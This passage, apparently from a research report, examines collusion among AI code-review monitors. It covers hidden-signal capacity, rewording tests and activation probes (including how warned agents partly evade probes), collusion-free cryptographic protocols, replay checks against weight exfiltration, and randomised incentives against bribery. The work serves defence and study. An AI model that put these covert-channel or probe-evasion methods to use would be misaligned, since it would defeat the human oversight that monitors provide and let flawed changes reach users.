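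The second is hard to establish. Three copies of one model share nearly all their knowledge. Monitors from different vendors share less, but they still have concepts such as backdoors in common. Schroeder de Witt concedes that nobody has good tools for controlling what becomes common knowledge among AI agents.

The third condition can be checked with arithmetic. If the agent wants one change in 1,000 approved, the entropy of "is this the one?" is

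0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits per case,

or about 11 bits over 1,000 cases. A visible verdict of approve or flag can carry 1 bit per case, which is 88 times too much. Replacing scores with verdicts therefore doesn't help against this particular message, because both are far above the limit. Hiding the verdicts from other monitors does help, since it brings the capacity between monitors to zero if no other channel remains. But nothing similar is possible between the agent and a monitor. The monitor has to read the code, and even a short change has room for far more than one bit. If the monitors can recognise the change from what it does, they don't need a signal at all.

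This worst-case argument has not been tested by experiment, and it assumes that the monitor is already disposed to act on the signal. Limiting capacity is still worthwhile against colluders that still need to make a plan. Well-compressed English text takes very roughly one bit per character, so a 100-word instruction might take 600 bits. At 141 bits per 1,000 normal-looking verdicts, sending it would take more than 4,000 cases. Capacity limits also protect data whose sensitivity depends on having all of it, such as a long source file.

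Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow with capability. A more capable overseer can find and narrow more channels, but more capable colluders can make better use of whatever is left. This is also an argument rather than a measurement, but it supports directly limiting what an approval can do. The payment company could release each new version to 1% of its customers first, and require an engineer's approval for any change to the code that transfers money. A single "approve this one" message would then do less damage, however it reached the monitors.

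### Testing who reacts to the wording

Detection might catch collusion that isolation fails to prevent, but reading the agents' messages is not a reliable way to detect it. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes a blackjack game, built by Oxford researchers, in which one AI agent counts cards and secretly tells a teammate when to raise its bets. When the researchers asked another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for suspicious behaviour in the table talk, it marked every game as collusion.

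Denamganaï's partner-outsider test looks at the receiver instead. If a message contains a code, the intended partner should react to its exact wording, and an agent that doesn't know the code should not. The test uses logged conversations:

1. Take the prompt the suspected partner received and run its model on it several times, recording what it does.
2. Reword the suspicious message without changing its meaning, and run the model again.
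3. Repeat both steps with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
4. Measure how much the rewording changed each agent's behaviour, and subtract the outsider's result from the partner's.

The measure is the *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different behaviour). For two possible actions, it is simply the difference in how often the agent takes one of them. Suppose a monitor approves a code change 95% of the time as the agent wrote it, but 10% of the time after the operator has renamed the variables and reordered independent lines. An outsider approves both versions 10% of the time. The monitor's distance is then 0.85, the outsider's is 0, and the gap is 0.85. (The test also subtracts the change that chance alone would produce.)

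Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers, running ten markets for each of five conditions. Two sellers could share a code in which one used the wording of its scripted messages to signal whether the other should keep or lower its price.

| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
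| Shared profit, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared profit, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared profit and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, and a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, and a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets. The gap was large in every case with a code and close to zero in the others. Two monitors that only read messages failed in opposite ways. One read the suspected sender's messages and found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. The other read every seller's messages and reported collusion in 9 of the 10 markets that had none, because honest sellers also talked about minimum prices.

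The test worked under favourable conditions. Denamganaï gave the sellers their code, chose one that rewording would destroy, and scripted the sender, so the experiment doesn't show that models would invent or hide such a code themselves. The colluders also didn't know about the test. The test misses messages that depend on meaning rather than wording, and collusion that needs no messages, such as that of the sellers who shared their profits.

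Choosing an outsider is especially hard for a panel, because a fresh copy of a monitor has the same weights. If training put the code in those weights, the outsider reacts to it too and the gap shrinks. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider built on another company's model. An operator could do this with its code reviewers, though two different models may also react differently to rewording for reasons unrelated to collusion.

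### What activation probes detect

Developers can also look inside a model with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while producing text). Oxford Engineering reports that in the blackjack game, the best probe-based method for each of four model families separated colluding games from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random colluding case higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

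*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested whether such results hold up, using 2,500 simulated committee meetings and 1,476 code reviews. In each, a group of agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a secret instruction to push the worse option, which in code review meant approving a flawed change. Others received the same instruction but refused it. Earlier tests had not included such agents. The experiments showed three ways an evaluation can make a detector look better than it is.

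The first is scoring after the vote. A trivial rule that flags a meeting if anyone voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Two language models that read the discussion also did worse before the vote, with an AUROC of 0.67 instead of 0.97. An operator needs the warning before acting on a verdict, so only the score before the vote matters for prevention.

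Probes can also detect the instruction instead of the decision to follow it. A probe built by the published method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The best new probe separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. On code reviews it fell to 0.75. A second published method, which looks for unusual activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

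Finally, comparisons with monitors that read text can be unfair because the text may contain no evidence of collusion. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder openly argued for the target before the vote. The best monitor the researchers could build to read the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest meetings. An isolated panel has no discussion to read, so this kind of monitor would have even less evidence there.

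To find a signal of the decision itself, the researchers gave agents the same secret invitation and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices could still partly separate colluders from refusers when the instruction was removed (AUROC 0.73). Used as an alarm, the probe caught 45% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 24% at 0.1%.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 cases involve collusion. At the 1% setting, the probe catches 9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 is real. At the 0.1% setting, about 5 of 15 alarms are real, but the probe misses three-quarters of the collusion. Engineers might accept either setting if each alarm only means reading one more code change, but neither provides good enough evidence to retire a monitor.

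The results are more encouraging for collusion that comes from training. The researchers fine-tuned some agents to collude without any instruction in the prompt, and the instruction-based probe separated them from harmless agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold set earlier, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the harmless groups. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms on these groups but caught only 14% of the colluding ones. An operator would have to reset the threshold using cases known to be honest. The fine-tuned agents' collusion was also obvious, since they voted for the target almost every time.

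Colluders that know about a probe are harder to catch. Warning agents that someone was reading their internal state reduced the share of attempts caught from 87% to 71%, and also telling colluders to evade the probe reduced it to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The researchers did not train any agents to defeat the probe.

Probes also need access to activations, which outside vendors rarely provide, so an operator whose monitors come from other companies usually has to look for collusion in their behaviour. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation but does not yet measure its performance. The detector combines several statistics, including measures of whether one agent's output predicts another's success across many runs, whether that pattern disappears when the agents' identities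 are shuffled, and whether the timing or use of tools is unusual. An operator could similarly check whether two monitors wrongly approve the same changes more often than chance would explain, though shared blind spots would produce the same pattern.

Ghanem's analysis also predicts that below a certain rate of hidden communication, any detector of this kind does no better than chance. A message that singles out one change in 1,000 takes only about 11 bits over all 1,000 cases, so the message an operator has most reason to fear may also be one of the hardest to detect.

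## Protocols that leave no room for hidden messages

An operator may be able to prevent hidden messages even if it can't detect them. A monitor can hide a message only where it has a choice, for example between two natural wordings or among many random salts. If the rules allow exactly one message at each step, the monitor can't hide anything in it. Matt Lepinski, Silvio Micali and abhi shelat developed this idea in *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005).

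This work started with poker. Players who don't trust any dealer can deal the cards themselves by exchanging encrypted messages. But encryption needs random numbers, and two cheats can use those numbers to tell each other their hands. The protocol therefore gives them a channel they wouldn't have had with an honest dealer. In 1985, the cryptographer Claude Crépeau had asked whether a protocol could remove this channel entirely.

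### Players in separate cages

The standard of comparison is an imaginary game in which each player sits in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can talk only to a trusted party. The trusted party deals the cards, receives each player's actions and tells each player only what the rules allow them to know.

A protocol is *collusion-free* if dishonest players who use it can achieve only what they could achieve in the cages. Standard cryptographic definitions of security don't require this. They treat all the dishonest players as a single attacker, which assumes that these players can already talk to each other.

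Even players in the cages can collude in some ways. They can agree on a strategy before they enter and share what they learned after they leave. A player's actions also affect what the others learn, so a raise can be a signal. No protocol can remove such signals, because they are part of the game. A real protocol also can't stop players from winking, coughing or timing their messages, so other measures have to block those channels.

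On a panel, the monitors are the players, the operator is the trusted party, and a verdict is an action.

### Fixing the randomness before the game

The protocol has two phases. In the first, before anyone has cards, the players jointly generate all the random numbers the cryptography will need and publish commitments to them. Each player learns only its own numbers. Cheating players can hide messages in this phase, but they have no cards to talk about yet, so they can exchange only what they could have discussed before the game.

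In the second phase, the players use those numbers to play the game. Once a player chooses an action, such as a raise, the numbers determine every bit of the messages that must follow. The other players cannot predict these messages, but they can check that each is the only valid one. An honest player who receives anything else ends the game.

Players can't publish their random numbers to allow this check, because those numbers keep their cards secret. The usual solution is a zero-knowledge proof that the player has followed the rules. But an ordinary zero-knowledge proof needs fresh random numbers, and players can hide messages in those too.

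*Fair-Zero Knowledge* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat) gives the example of an auctioneer who sells a series of similar prints. The bidders encrypt their bids, and after each sale the auctioneer proves in zero knowledge who won. Many different proofs would be valid, so a dishonest auctioneer could pick one whose first 20 bits match those of the winning bid. An accomplice would then know how much to offer for the next print. Telling the auctioneer to derive all the random numbers from one fixed seed wouldn't help, because nobody could check whether the auctioneer had done so.

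Lepinski and colleagues solve this with *unique zero-knowledge proofs*. The prover first publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key. After that, it can produce only one acceptable proof of a statement for each *witness* it knows, where a witness is secret information that shows the statement is true.

The statement must therefore have only one witness, or the prover could choose between several. Suppose the prover wants to show that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Swapping the colours turns one solution into five others, so the prover could choose among at least six proofs and send up to 2.6 bits. Statements about encrypted data usually avoid this problem, since most encrypted messages decrypt in only one way.

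The secret key creates another difficulty, because anyone who has it can read the witness from the proof. If a player chose its own key, it could tell an accomplice the key in advance. To prevent this, at the end of the first phase each player puts a message for every other player into a sealed paper envelope. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one, so nobody can pass on what they have just read. Each player's secret key depends on all the messages it receives. If at least one player is honest, the accomplices are missing at least one of those messages and cannot work out the key.

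### What the theorems allow and rule out

*Collusion-Free Protocols* proves four theorems about which games can have such a protocol. A game is finite if it has a fixed number of players, stages and possible actions. An action is public if everyone learns it immediately, and a broadcast is a message that all players see.

| Theorem | Games | Channels | Is there a collusion-free protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|
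| 1 | Finite, with public actions | Broadcast and envelopes | Yes, for every such game |
| 2 | Finite, with public actions | Broadcast only | Not for some games |
| 3 | No fixed end, with public actions | Broadcast and envelopes | Not for some games |
| 4 | Finite, with private actions | Broadcast and envelopes | Not for some games |

Theorem 1 assumes that *trapdoor permutations* exist. These are functions that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can practically reverse. Many encryption systems rely on them.

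The proofs of the other three theorems use versions of one card game. Player 1 privately sees three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 then publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 guesses the second and player 3 the third. Suppose players 1 and 2 collude. In the cages, if player 1 always guesses correctly, its guess reveals nothing about the second card, so player 2 is right only half the time.

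If the players can only broadcast, the colluders can do better. Before the game, they agree on every random number player 1 will use, including its decryption keys. Player 2 sees the same messages as player 1 and can therefore work out everything player 1 can, including the colour of the second card. Both always guess correctly, although player 1 sends only the messages the protocol requires. This proves Theorem 2 and explains why the protocol needs envelopes or some other private channel.

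In Theorem 3, the players repeat the card game for as long as player 1 likes. Player 1 can use its guesses to reveal the contents of its envelopes, one bit per round. After it has revealed everything, player 2 knows as much as player 1, and the envelopes no longer protect anyone. In a finite game, the designers can calculate in advance how many bits the actions could leak and choose keys that stay safe despite the leak.

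Theorem 4 concerns actions that the other players aren't supposed to see. In the cages, a private action may reveal nothing to them. In a real protocol, the player has to send the action encrypted, and the others see the encrypted message even if they can't read it. Since the random numbers are already fixed, a different action produces a different encrypted message, so a player can choose an action for the message it produces.

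Whether a task has a collusion-free protocol can depend on a small detail of the rules. Poker has one if players announce which cards they are replacing, but not if they announce only how many. *Steganography and collusion in cryptographic protocols* (Lepinski, 2006) concludes that many tasks have no collusion-free protocol even with envelopes.

### A mediator instead of envelopes

Paper envelopes are hard to use securely. Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (2008), point out that someone would have to control their timing, markings and even temperature. They propose adding randomness instead of removing it. The players can communicate only through a *mediator*, which re-randomises all messages so that any hidden message disappears.

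Their commitment scheme shows how this works:

1. The sender seals a value *m* in a commitment *C*. It sends *C* to the mediator and proves in zero knowledge that it knows what *C* contains.
2. The mediator seals *C* inside a second commitment, *C*′, using a random number of its own, and sends *C*′ to the receiver.
3. To open the commitment, the sender gives the mediator *m* and the random number it used.
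4. The mediator passes on only *m*, and proves in zero knowledge that *C*′ contains a commitment to *m*.

The receiver sees only one thing that the sender chose, the value *m*. The mediator does not pass on the sender's random number, which could have contained a message.

A dishonest mediator can carry messages between colluders, which removes the protection against collusion. The ordinary guarantees still hold, so the mediator cannot read *m* before the sender opens the commitment, and it cannot open *C*′ as a different value.

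Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (2009), extended the method to any result that several parties might want to compute from private inputs. They start with an ordinary secure protocol. When a player is due to send a message, the player and the mediator compute it together so that only the mediator learns it. The mediator then gives each of the other players a separate commitment to the message. At the end, the mediator helps each player compute the result that player is entitled to see.

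The players therefore never read each other's messages. This protects against collusion even if every player is dishonest, as long as the mediator is honest, whereas the envelope protocol needs at least one honest player.

Quitting can also be a signal. In a protocol with 1,000 rounds, a player that chooses when to quit can send about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The 2008 definition allowed this, and its inventors conjectured that it was unavoidable. The 2009 protocol disproved the conjecture. If a player quits, the mediator continues with sealed dummy messages, and the other players learn only at the end that someone quit. They don't learn who quit or when, so quitting sends just one bit.

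In both protocols, players need some way to know each other's public keys. Otherwise, a dishonest mediator could split the players into groups and run a separate computation with each.

Some auctions already work in a similar way. Alwen and colleagues describe one in which the Israeli health fund Maccabi put competing insurance companies in separate rooms and searched their representatives for phones. An auctioneer went from room to room to report the last round's results and collect new bids, a job that a server could have done.

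### When colluders have another channel

A collusion-free protocol is not enough if the players have even a small channel outside it. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) shows this by adding a strange feature to such a protocol. Player 1 may give the mediator a message of 2λ bits, where λ is a fixed number, and receives a random password of λ bits. If player 1 sends the password to player 2 through the outside channel, player 2 can enter it and get the message from the mediator.

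Without an outside channel, player 2 has to guess the password and succeeds with probability 1/2^λ, so the protocol is still collusion-free. But if an outside channel can carry λ bits, player 1 can send the password through it, and player 2 receives 2λ bits, twice what the channel can carry.

A *collusion-preserving* protocol rules this out. Players with any given outside channel can communicate no more through the protocol than they could in the cages with that same channel. This matters for a panel that handles many cases at once, because a leak in one case can serve as the outside channel for another.

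The 2012 paper also proves that a communication system must have three properties to support collusion-preserving protocols for every reasonable task. The first is isolation, meaning that the system lets players communicate no more than the task itself does. Ordinary networks and broadcast channels lack this property for almost any interesting task. The second is independent randomness, without which players could predict or control everything the system sends. The third is programmability, meaning that the system's behaviour can be set to suit the task. A mediator has all three properties. If the mediator is malicious, the 2012 protocol still provides ordinary security.

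Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2022), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, replace the mediator with a broadcast channel and trusted hardware tokens, which an honest party has to produce. The protocol protects against collusion only as long as nobody quits. If someone does, ordinary security remains and the protocol identifies a dishonest player. Ciampi and colleagues therefore add a deposit that makes quitting unprofitable, which works only against colluders who care about the money.

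### Observers that only read

A mediator has to handle every message. *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an observer that reads the messages but cannot change them. Its example is malware on a government computer that tries to hide classified data in ordinary network traffic.

In the protocol, each of the two parties publishes one message in advance, which fixes the randomness it will use later. After that, the parties cannot practically find two different conversations that the observer would accept as proofs of the same statement. If the computer published its message before the malware arrived, the malware cannot use the proof to leak data without alerting the observer.

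The protocol needs no envelopes, and only one of the two parties has to be honest when it publishes its first message. If both are dishonest at that point, such proofs are impossible, except for statements that are easy to check without a proof.

*Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection* (Quach, Tyner and Wichs, 2025) achieves something similar with single-message proofs. Their security rests on *learning with errors*, a problem about mathematical lattices. Earlier proofs of this type relied on quadratic residuosity, a problem related to factoring that a large quantum computer could solve. Quach and colleagues also found and repaired a circular step in the earlier work. An observer can use the new proofs to monitor any type of computation for hidden leaks.

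### An operator as mediator

Although these protocols weren't designed for AI monitors, much of the theory carries over. An operator that hosts all three code reviewers can act as the mediator with hardly any cryptography. Each monitor sends its verdict to the operator's software, which passes on either nothing or a single word, "approve" or "flag". This is the game with the cages, and the operator is the trusted party. This arrangement works even if all three monitors are dishonest.

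As with sealed verdicts, cryptography is useful when the monitors belong to rival developers, who may not want the operator to see their private data. Under the 2009 protocol, a dishonest operator could help the monitors collude or stop the computation, but it couldn't read private inputs or falsify the result. However, developers who run their monitors on their own servers can contact each other over the internet, so the monitors aren't isolated. The operator could isolate the monitors by hosting them itself, but it could then read everything they process. A collusion-preserving protocol guarantees only that it adds nothing to the channels the developers already have.

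### Public actions and secret verdicts

Theorem 1 covers panels whose verdicts everyone sees. It assumes that the players act one at a time, but *Collusion-Free Protocols* notes that the definition extends to simultaneous actions if they can broadcast simultaneously. A panel that reveals all its verdicts at once would fit the extended definition.

But an operator worried about bribery wants to keep the verdicts secret, so that monitors cannot prove how they voted. Secret verdicts are private actions, and Theorem 4 proves that no method works for all games with private actions. A method could still exist for some panels with secret verdicts, though the theorem's proof technique applies to a broad class of these games. Without a mediator, the operator may have to choose between preventing hidden messages among the monitors and making verdicts hard to sell.

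With a mediator, the operator can announce the panel's decision and keep the individual verdicts to itself, because the 2009 protocol gives each player only the output meant for that player.

*Collusion-Free Protocols* also describes a compromise in which the trusted party privately gives a player a random code for each possible action. On a panel, a monitor might receive 4182 for "approve" and 9305 for "flag", then publish the code for its verdict. Everyone sees the code, but only the monitor and the trusted party know what it means. The codes leave more room for signals than fully secret verdicts would in the cages, because the other monitors see each code and a monitor can choose its verdict to publish the code it wants. Colluders still generally have much less power than they would under an ordinary secure protocol with secret actions.

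### Signals in the verdicts themselves

As in the cages, monitors that see each other's verdicts can still use them as signals, one bit per case. A monitor could send a 128-bit key this way in only 128 cases. A standing panel also resembles the repeated card game of Theorem 3, because it has no fixed end.

The operator can turn this into a finite game by dividing the work into sessions of, say, 1,000 cases. Each session needs new keys that stay safe even if 1,000 bits about them leak. These keys protect the cryptography, but the monitors can still use the same 1,000 bits to tell each other something else. To prevent that, the operator must hide the verdicts from the monitors.

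Free-text explanations are much harder to control, because the whole text is the action. Theorem 1 formally applies to explanations of limited length, since there are only finitely many of them. But the guarantee would be of little use, because even a monitor in a cage could send a long message in its explanation.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies the idea of a single acceptable message to language models. A small program checks every message and accepts only those in a standard form, with fixed fields and a fixed order. Colluders can still hide information in any choice the form leaves them. For example, a monitor that can choose which of eight bugs to report first can send 3 bits. The operator could require monitors to list bugs by line number, but it couldn't tell whether a monitor had left one out on purpose.

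Tailor used small open models to test several ways of handling messages. It measured how much more often a decoder recovered a hidden state from the messages than the best blind guess would have.

| Handling of messages | Decoder's advantage | Usefulness of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.5 percentage points | 0.705 |
| Paraphrased | 24.1 points | 0.704 |
| Fixed format | 0.0 points | 0.900 |

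The fixed format removed the signal that the decoder had been using and made the messages more useful, though a better decoder might still find a signal. The decoder's advantage also depended on the type of task. In a separate set of tests, it was about 35 points for planning and negotiation but only 4 for group decisions. Tailor attributes such differences to the number of valid choices a task leaves open. Approving or flagging a code change leaves only two, so it should be among the easier tasks to control.

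### Replaying a monitor

*Collusion-Free Protocols* notes that preventing collusion would be trivial if players could commit to a complete strategy in advance and let a secure computation play for them. But writing down a complete strategy for poker would take more symbols than the universe has particles. An AI monitor built on a language model already has its complete strategy on file, because its weights, its instructions and the seed for its random choices together determine what it will write in response to any input. This might help an operator that has all three, since the operator can run the monitor again and check that the text is the same.

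*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used such replays against a different threat, a hacked server that hides a model's weights in its ordinary responses. Two runs don't always match exactly because of small differences in hardware and software, so an attacker can still hide a little information. For a model with 30 billion parameters, replaying reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, with fewer than 1% false alarms. Stealing a one-terabyte model could then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

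A replay can show that nobody changed the monitor's words after the model chose them, but not that the model chose them honestly. Rinberg and colleagues point out that their scheme offers no defence if revealing the weights is part of the model's intended behaviour. Replay also offers no defence against a plan that monitors shared before the case began. If training has taught a monitor to use a certain phrase as a signal, it will use the phrase again in the replay, and the two texts will match.

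## Using private incentives to make bribery expensive

Even when hidden channels are closed, a monitor still needs a reason to refuse a bribe. Economists have worked on this problem since 1986, when Jean Tirole introduced a model in which a *principal* (here, the operator) hires a monitor to check an agent, and the monitor and agent can agree to hide evidence and share the gain.

The obvious defence is to reward the monitor more for reporting a flaw than the agent gains by hiding it. If hiding the flaw is worth 10 points to the agent, it has no reason to offer a bribe of more than 10 points, so a slightly larger reward makes reporting the better choice for the monitor. But the operator must then give that reward for every report, and economists have looked for schemes that require less total reward.

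### Deals between parties with secrets

*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studied colluders who have private information and so bargain without knowing what a deal is worth to the other side. Each can gain by exaggerating its price, so some deals that would benefit both fail. In the paper's settings, the principal could prevent collusion without accepting a worse outcome if the colluders' private information was uncorrelated. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) found that the principal has to accept a worse outcome when the information is correlated. This result is discouraging for a panel of similar models, because each can predict much of the others' information.

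*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) showed that collusion costs the principal nothing in a much larger class of cases. In its example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is known only to that supplier and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In an ordinary auction, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer pays 1. The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must then pay the winner its bid to do the job. This way, the buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers agree between themselves.

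Che and Kim call this selling the firm to the coalition. It works for risk-neutral parties, and if their information is correlated, it generally needs more than two of them. It doesn't suit code review, because the monitors would have to bear the full cost of any bad change they let through, and a language model can't compensate a payment company's customers.

### A wage that only the monitor knows

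If the colluders have no useful secrets, the operator can create some. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, do this by randomising the monitor's wage. In their simplest case, an agent gains *g* from a misdeed and loses a larger amount *k* if the monitor reports it. The monitor earns a wage *w*. If it hides the misdeed, the operator finds out with probability *q* and withholds the wage. Taking a bribe therefore costs the monitor *qw* on average, so it accepts any bribe above that.

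Suppose *g* = 10, *k* = 20 and *q* = 0.5. With a fixed wage, the operator has to make the smallest acceptable bribe as large as the agent's gain, so *qw* = 10 and *w* = 20.

Now suppose the operator pays half the monitors 20 and the other half nothing, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. A token bribe works only on the unpaid half. The agent gains 10 when the monitor accepts and loses 10 when it refuses and reports, so its average gain is zero. A bribe of 10 works on everyone but uses up the whole gain. No offer makes the misdeed profitable, and the average wage has fallen from 20 to 10.

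The cheapest distribution spreads the wages out so that every possible bribe up to 10 leaves the agent with exactly zero. The share of monitors earning *w* or less is then

*F*(*w*) = (*k* − *g*) / (*k* − *qw*).

With these numbers, half the monitors earn nothing, two-thirds earn 10 or less, and none earns more than 20. The average wage is

(*g*/*q*) × [1 − ((*k* − *g*)/*g*) × ln(*k*/(*k* − *g*))] ≈ 6.1,

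a saving of 69% compared with the fixed wage. Ortner and Chassang show that the saving always exceeds 50% when the penalty is at least twice the gain.

New York police did something similar in Operation Ampscam, when officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who doesn't know which inspectors are police officers must either offer a bribe large enough to tempt anyone or risk arrest.

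The operator can also keep the wage constant and vary *q*, the chance of catching a false report. Ortner and Chassang think this may be more practical, since unequal wages seem unfair and honest monitors lose nothing from closer scrutiny. For code reviewers, the operator could privately tell each monitor how likely engineers are to recheck its verdict, or how often it will be given a planted case whose answer the operator already knows.

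Random wages help in several variations of the model. In an online appendix, Ortner and Chassang show that random wages can still lower the cost of deterrence if monitors extort innocent agents by threatening false reports. Such wages also help if the agent offers the bribe before deciding whether to misbehave, although the best scheme then allows some misbehavior because preventing all of it would cost too much.

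### When extra randomness backfires

The 69% saving applies if monitors differ only in their wages. Real monitors may also differ in how reluctant they are to lie, and the agent may not know how reluctant each one is. In that case, adding uncertainty can help the agent.

Suppose a monitor's reluctance is the payment it requires to lie, beyond any wages it expects to lose. Reluctance ranges from 0 to 20 points, and the share of monitors with a reluctance below *x* is (*x*/20)², so few have a low one. If every monitor expects to lose 4 points in wages by lying, a bribe of 14 points persuades those with a reluctance below 10, or 25% of them. Now suppose the operator keeps the average loss at 4 points, but half the monitors expect to lose nothing and the other half 8 points. The same bribe persuades 49% of the first half and 9% of the second, or 29% overall, so the uneven losses leave more monitors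 open to bribery.

If most monitors have little reluctance, the effect reverses. Ortner and Chassang show that random wages are best if the cumulative distribution of reluctance is concave for values up to the penalty *k*, and a fixed wage is best if it is convex. They also show that, even without knowing the whole distribution, some random scheme will do better than a fixed wage if the agent's best bribe under the fixed wage is at most half of *k*.

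An operator is unlikely to know any of this about its monitors, but it can learn from their reports. Suppose most monitors have a medium incentive to be honest and flag 3% of comparable changes. A few have a low incentive and flag 2%, and a few have a high incentive and flag 5%, with the low and high incentives equally far from the medium one. Moving a few monitors from the medium incentive to the other two, split evenly, would raise the flag rate, because the low and high groups average 3.5%. Ortner and Chassang prove that a small change of this kind reduces misconduct. If agents behave as before, more flags mean monitors are refusing more bribes, which makes misconduct less profitable. If the low and high groups had averaged 2.5%, the operator should have made incentives more equal instead.

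Comparing total reports before and after a policy change doesn't show whether misconduct fell, because fewer reports can mean either less misconduct or more successful bribery. The method also assumes that each monitor responds only to its own incentives, and it supports only small policy changes.

### Bribes after an honest mistake

Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, point out a weakness in random wages, which are meant to keep the agent from misbehaving at all. If evidence sometimes turns up against an agent that tried to comply, that agent will always want to offer at least a small bribe, and some monitors will take it. Coding agents often write bugs by accident, so a panel monitoring them would face this problem constantly.

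Their remedy is to reward the agent as well when the monitor reports evidence. Suppose hiding a flaw is worth 1 point to the agent and the monitor combined. In the simplest scheme, the operator tosses a coin and tells only the monitor the result. A report earns the monitor half a point and the agent nothing if the coin landed heads, or the agent 1 point and the monitor nothing if it landed tails.

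If the agent offers less than half a point, the monitor accepts only after tails, when the agent would have received a full point without a bribe. If the agent offers half a point or more, the monitor always accepts, but the agent keeps at most half a point, no more than it could expect from a report. With a tiny bonus to break ties, no bribe is worth offering. The average cost is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 points, compared with just over 1 for a fixed reward.

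This is a *lemons problem*, a term from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market. The owners most eager to sell have the worst cars, so buyers distrust every offer. Similarly, a monitor that accepts a small bribe reveals that the agent didn't need to pay it.

### The card scheme

Giving both parties secrets makes deterrence cheaper still. Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023), in *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker*, presented a scheme based on a card game, which they developed further in the 2026 paper. Applied to a code reviewer, the simple version has three steps:

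1. The operator draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. It privately gives one to the monitor and the other to the agent as their "hands".
2. If the monitor reports no evidence, the change goes live and the operator pays nothing.
3. If the monitor reports evidence, the operator blocks the change and compares the hands. A party whose number is at least twice the other's receives 1.01 points. If neither number is that much larger, nobody receives anything.

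Each party wins with probability 1/4, so the operator loses 0.505 points per report on average. The two parties would share one point by hiding the evidence, so they seem to have a strong incentive to agree.

Suppose they consider an equal split of half a point each. A monitor with a hand of 1 wins whenever the agent's hand is 0.5 or lower, so it expects 0.505 points from reporting and refuses. Any party with a hand above 1/1.01, or about 0.99, also refuses. Everyone can work this out, so a party still willing to deal must have a hand below 0.99. Against such a partner, a hand of 0.99 is as good as a hand of 1 was before, so its holder refuses too. Each round of this reasoning removes about the top 1% of the remaining hands. After 70 rounds only hands below a half are left, and in the end nobody accepts.

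Uneven splits fail as well. Let the monitor's share be *b*, and let *M* and *A* be the highest hands with which the monitor and the agent would accept. A monitor with hand *M* wins against an accepting agent with probability *M*/(2*A*), so it accepts only if *b* is greater than *M*/(2*A*). The agent likewise needs 1 − *b* to be greater than *A*/(2*M*). Multiplying the two conditions gives

*b*(1 − *b*) > 1/4,

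which is impossible, because *b*(1 − *b*) is never more than 1/4.

### An arbitrator and a hidden card

The colluders can defeat this version with help from an arbitrator whom both trust. The arbitrator pays each of them 0.1 points to take part, and both tell it their hands. If one hand is at least twice the other, the arbitrator tells the monitor to report, and the winner keeps the prize. Otherwise it tells the monitor to hide the evidence and collects the full point. Neither colluder gains by lying, since neither receives any of the point from hidden evidence. The arbitrator collects 0.5 points on average and pays out 0.2, so it earns 0.3, and each colluder gets 0.1 more than without the deal.

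The arbitrator succeeds because it knows when a report would pay nobody. Clausen and Stapenhurst keep it from knowing this by adding a third random number, *y*, also between 0 and 1, which the operator hides until after the report. A party now wins if *y* times its own number is at least the other party's number. The parties' numbers alone no longer determine who wins, and a party with any number above zero has some chance. If the arbitrator offered the same deal, both parties would claim to have high numbers to get a report and a chance at the prize.

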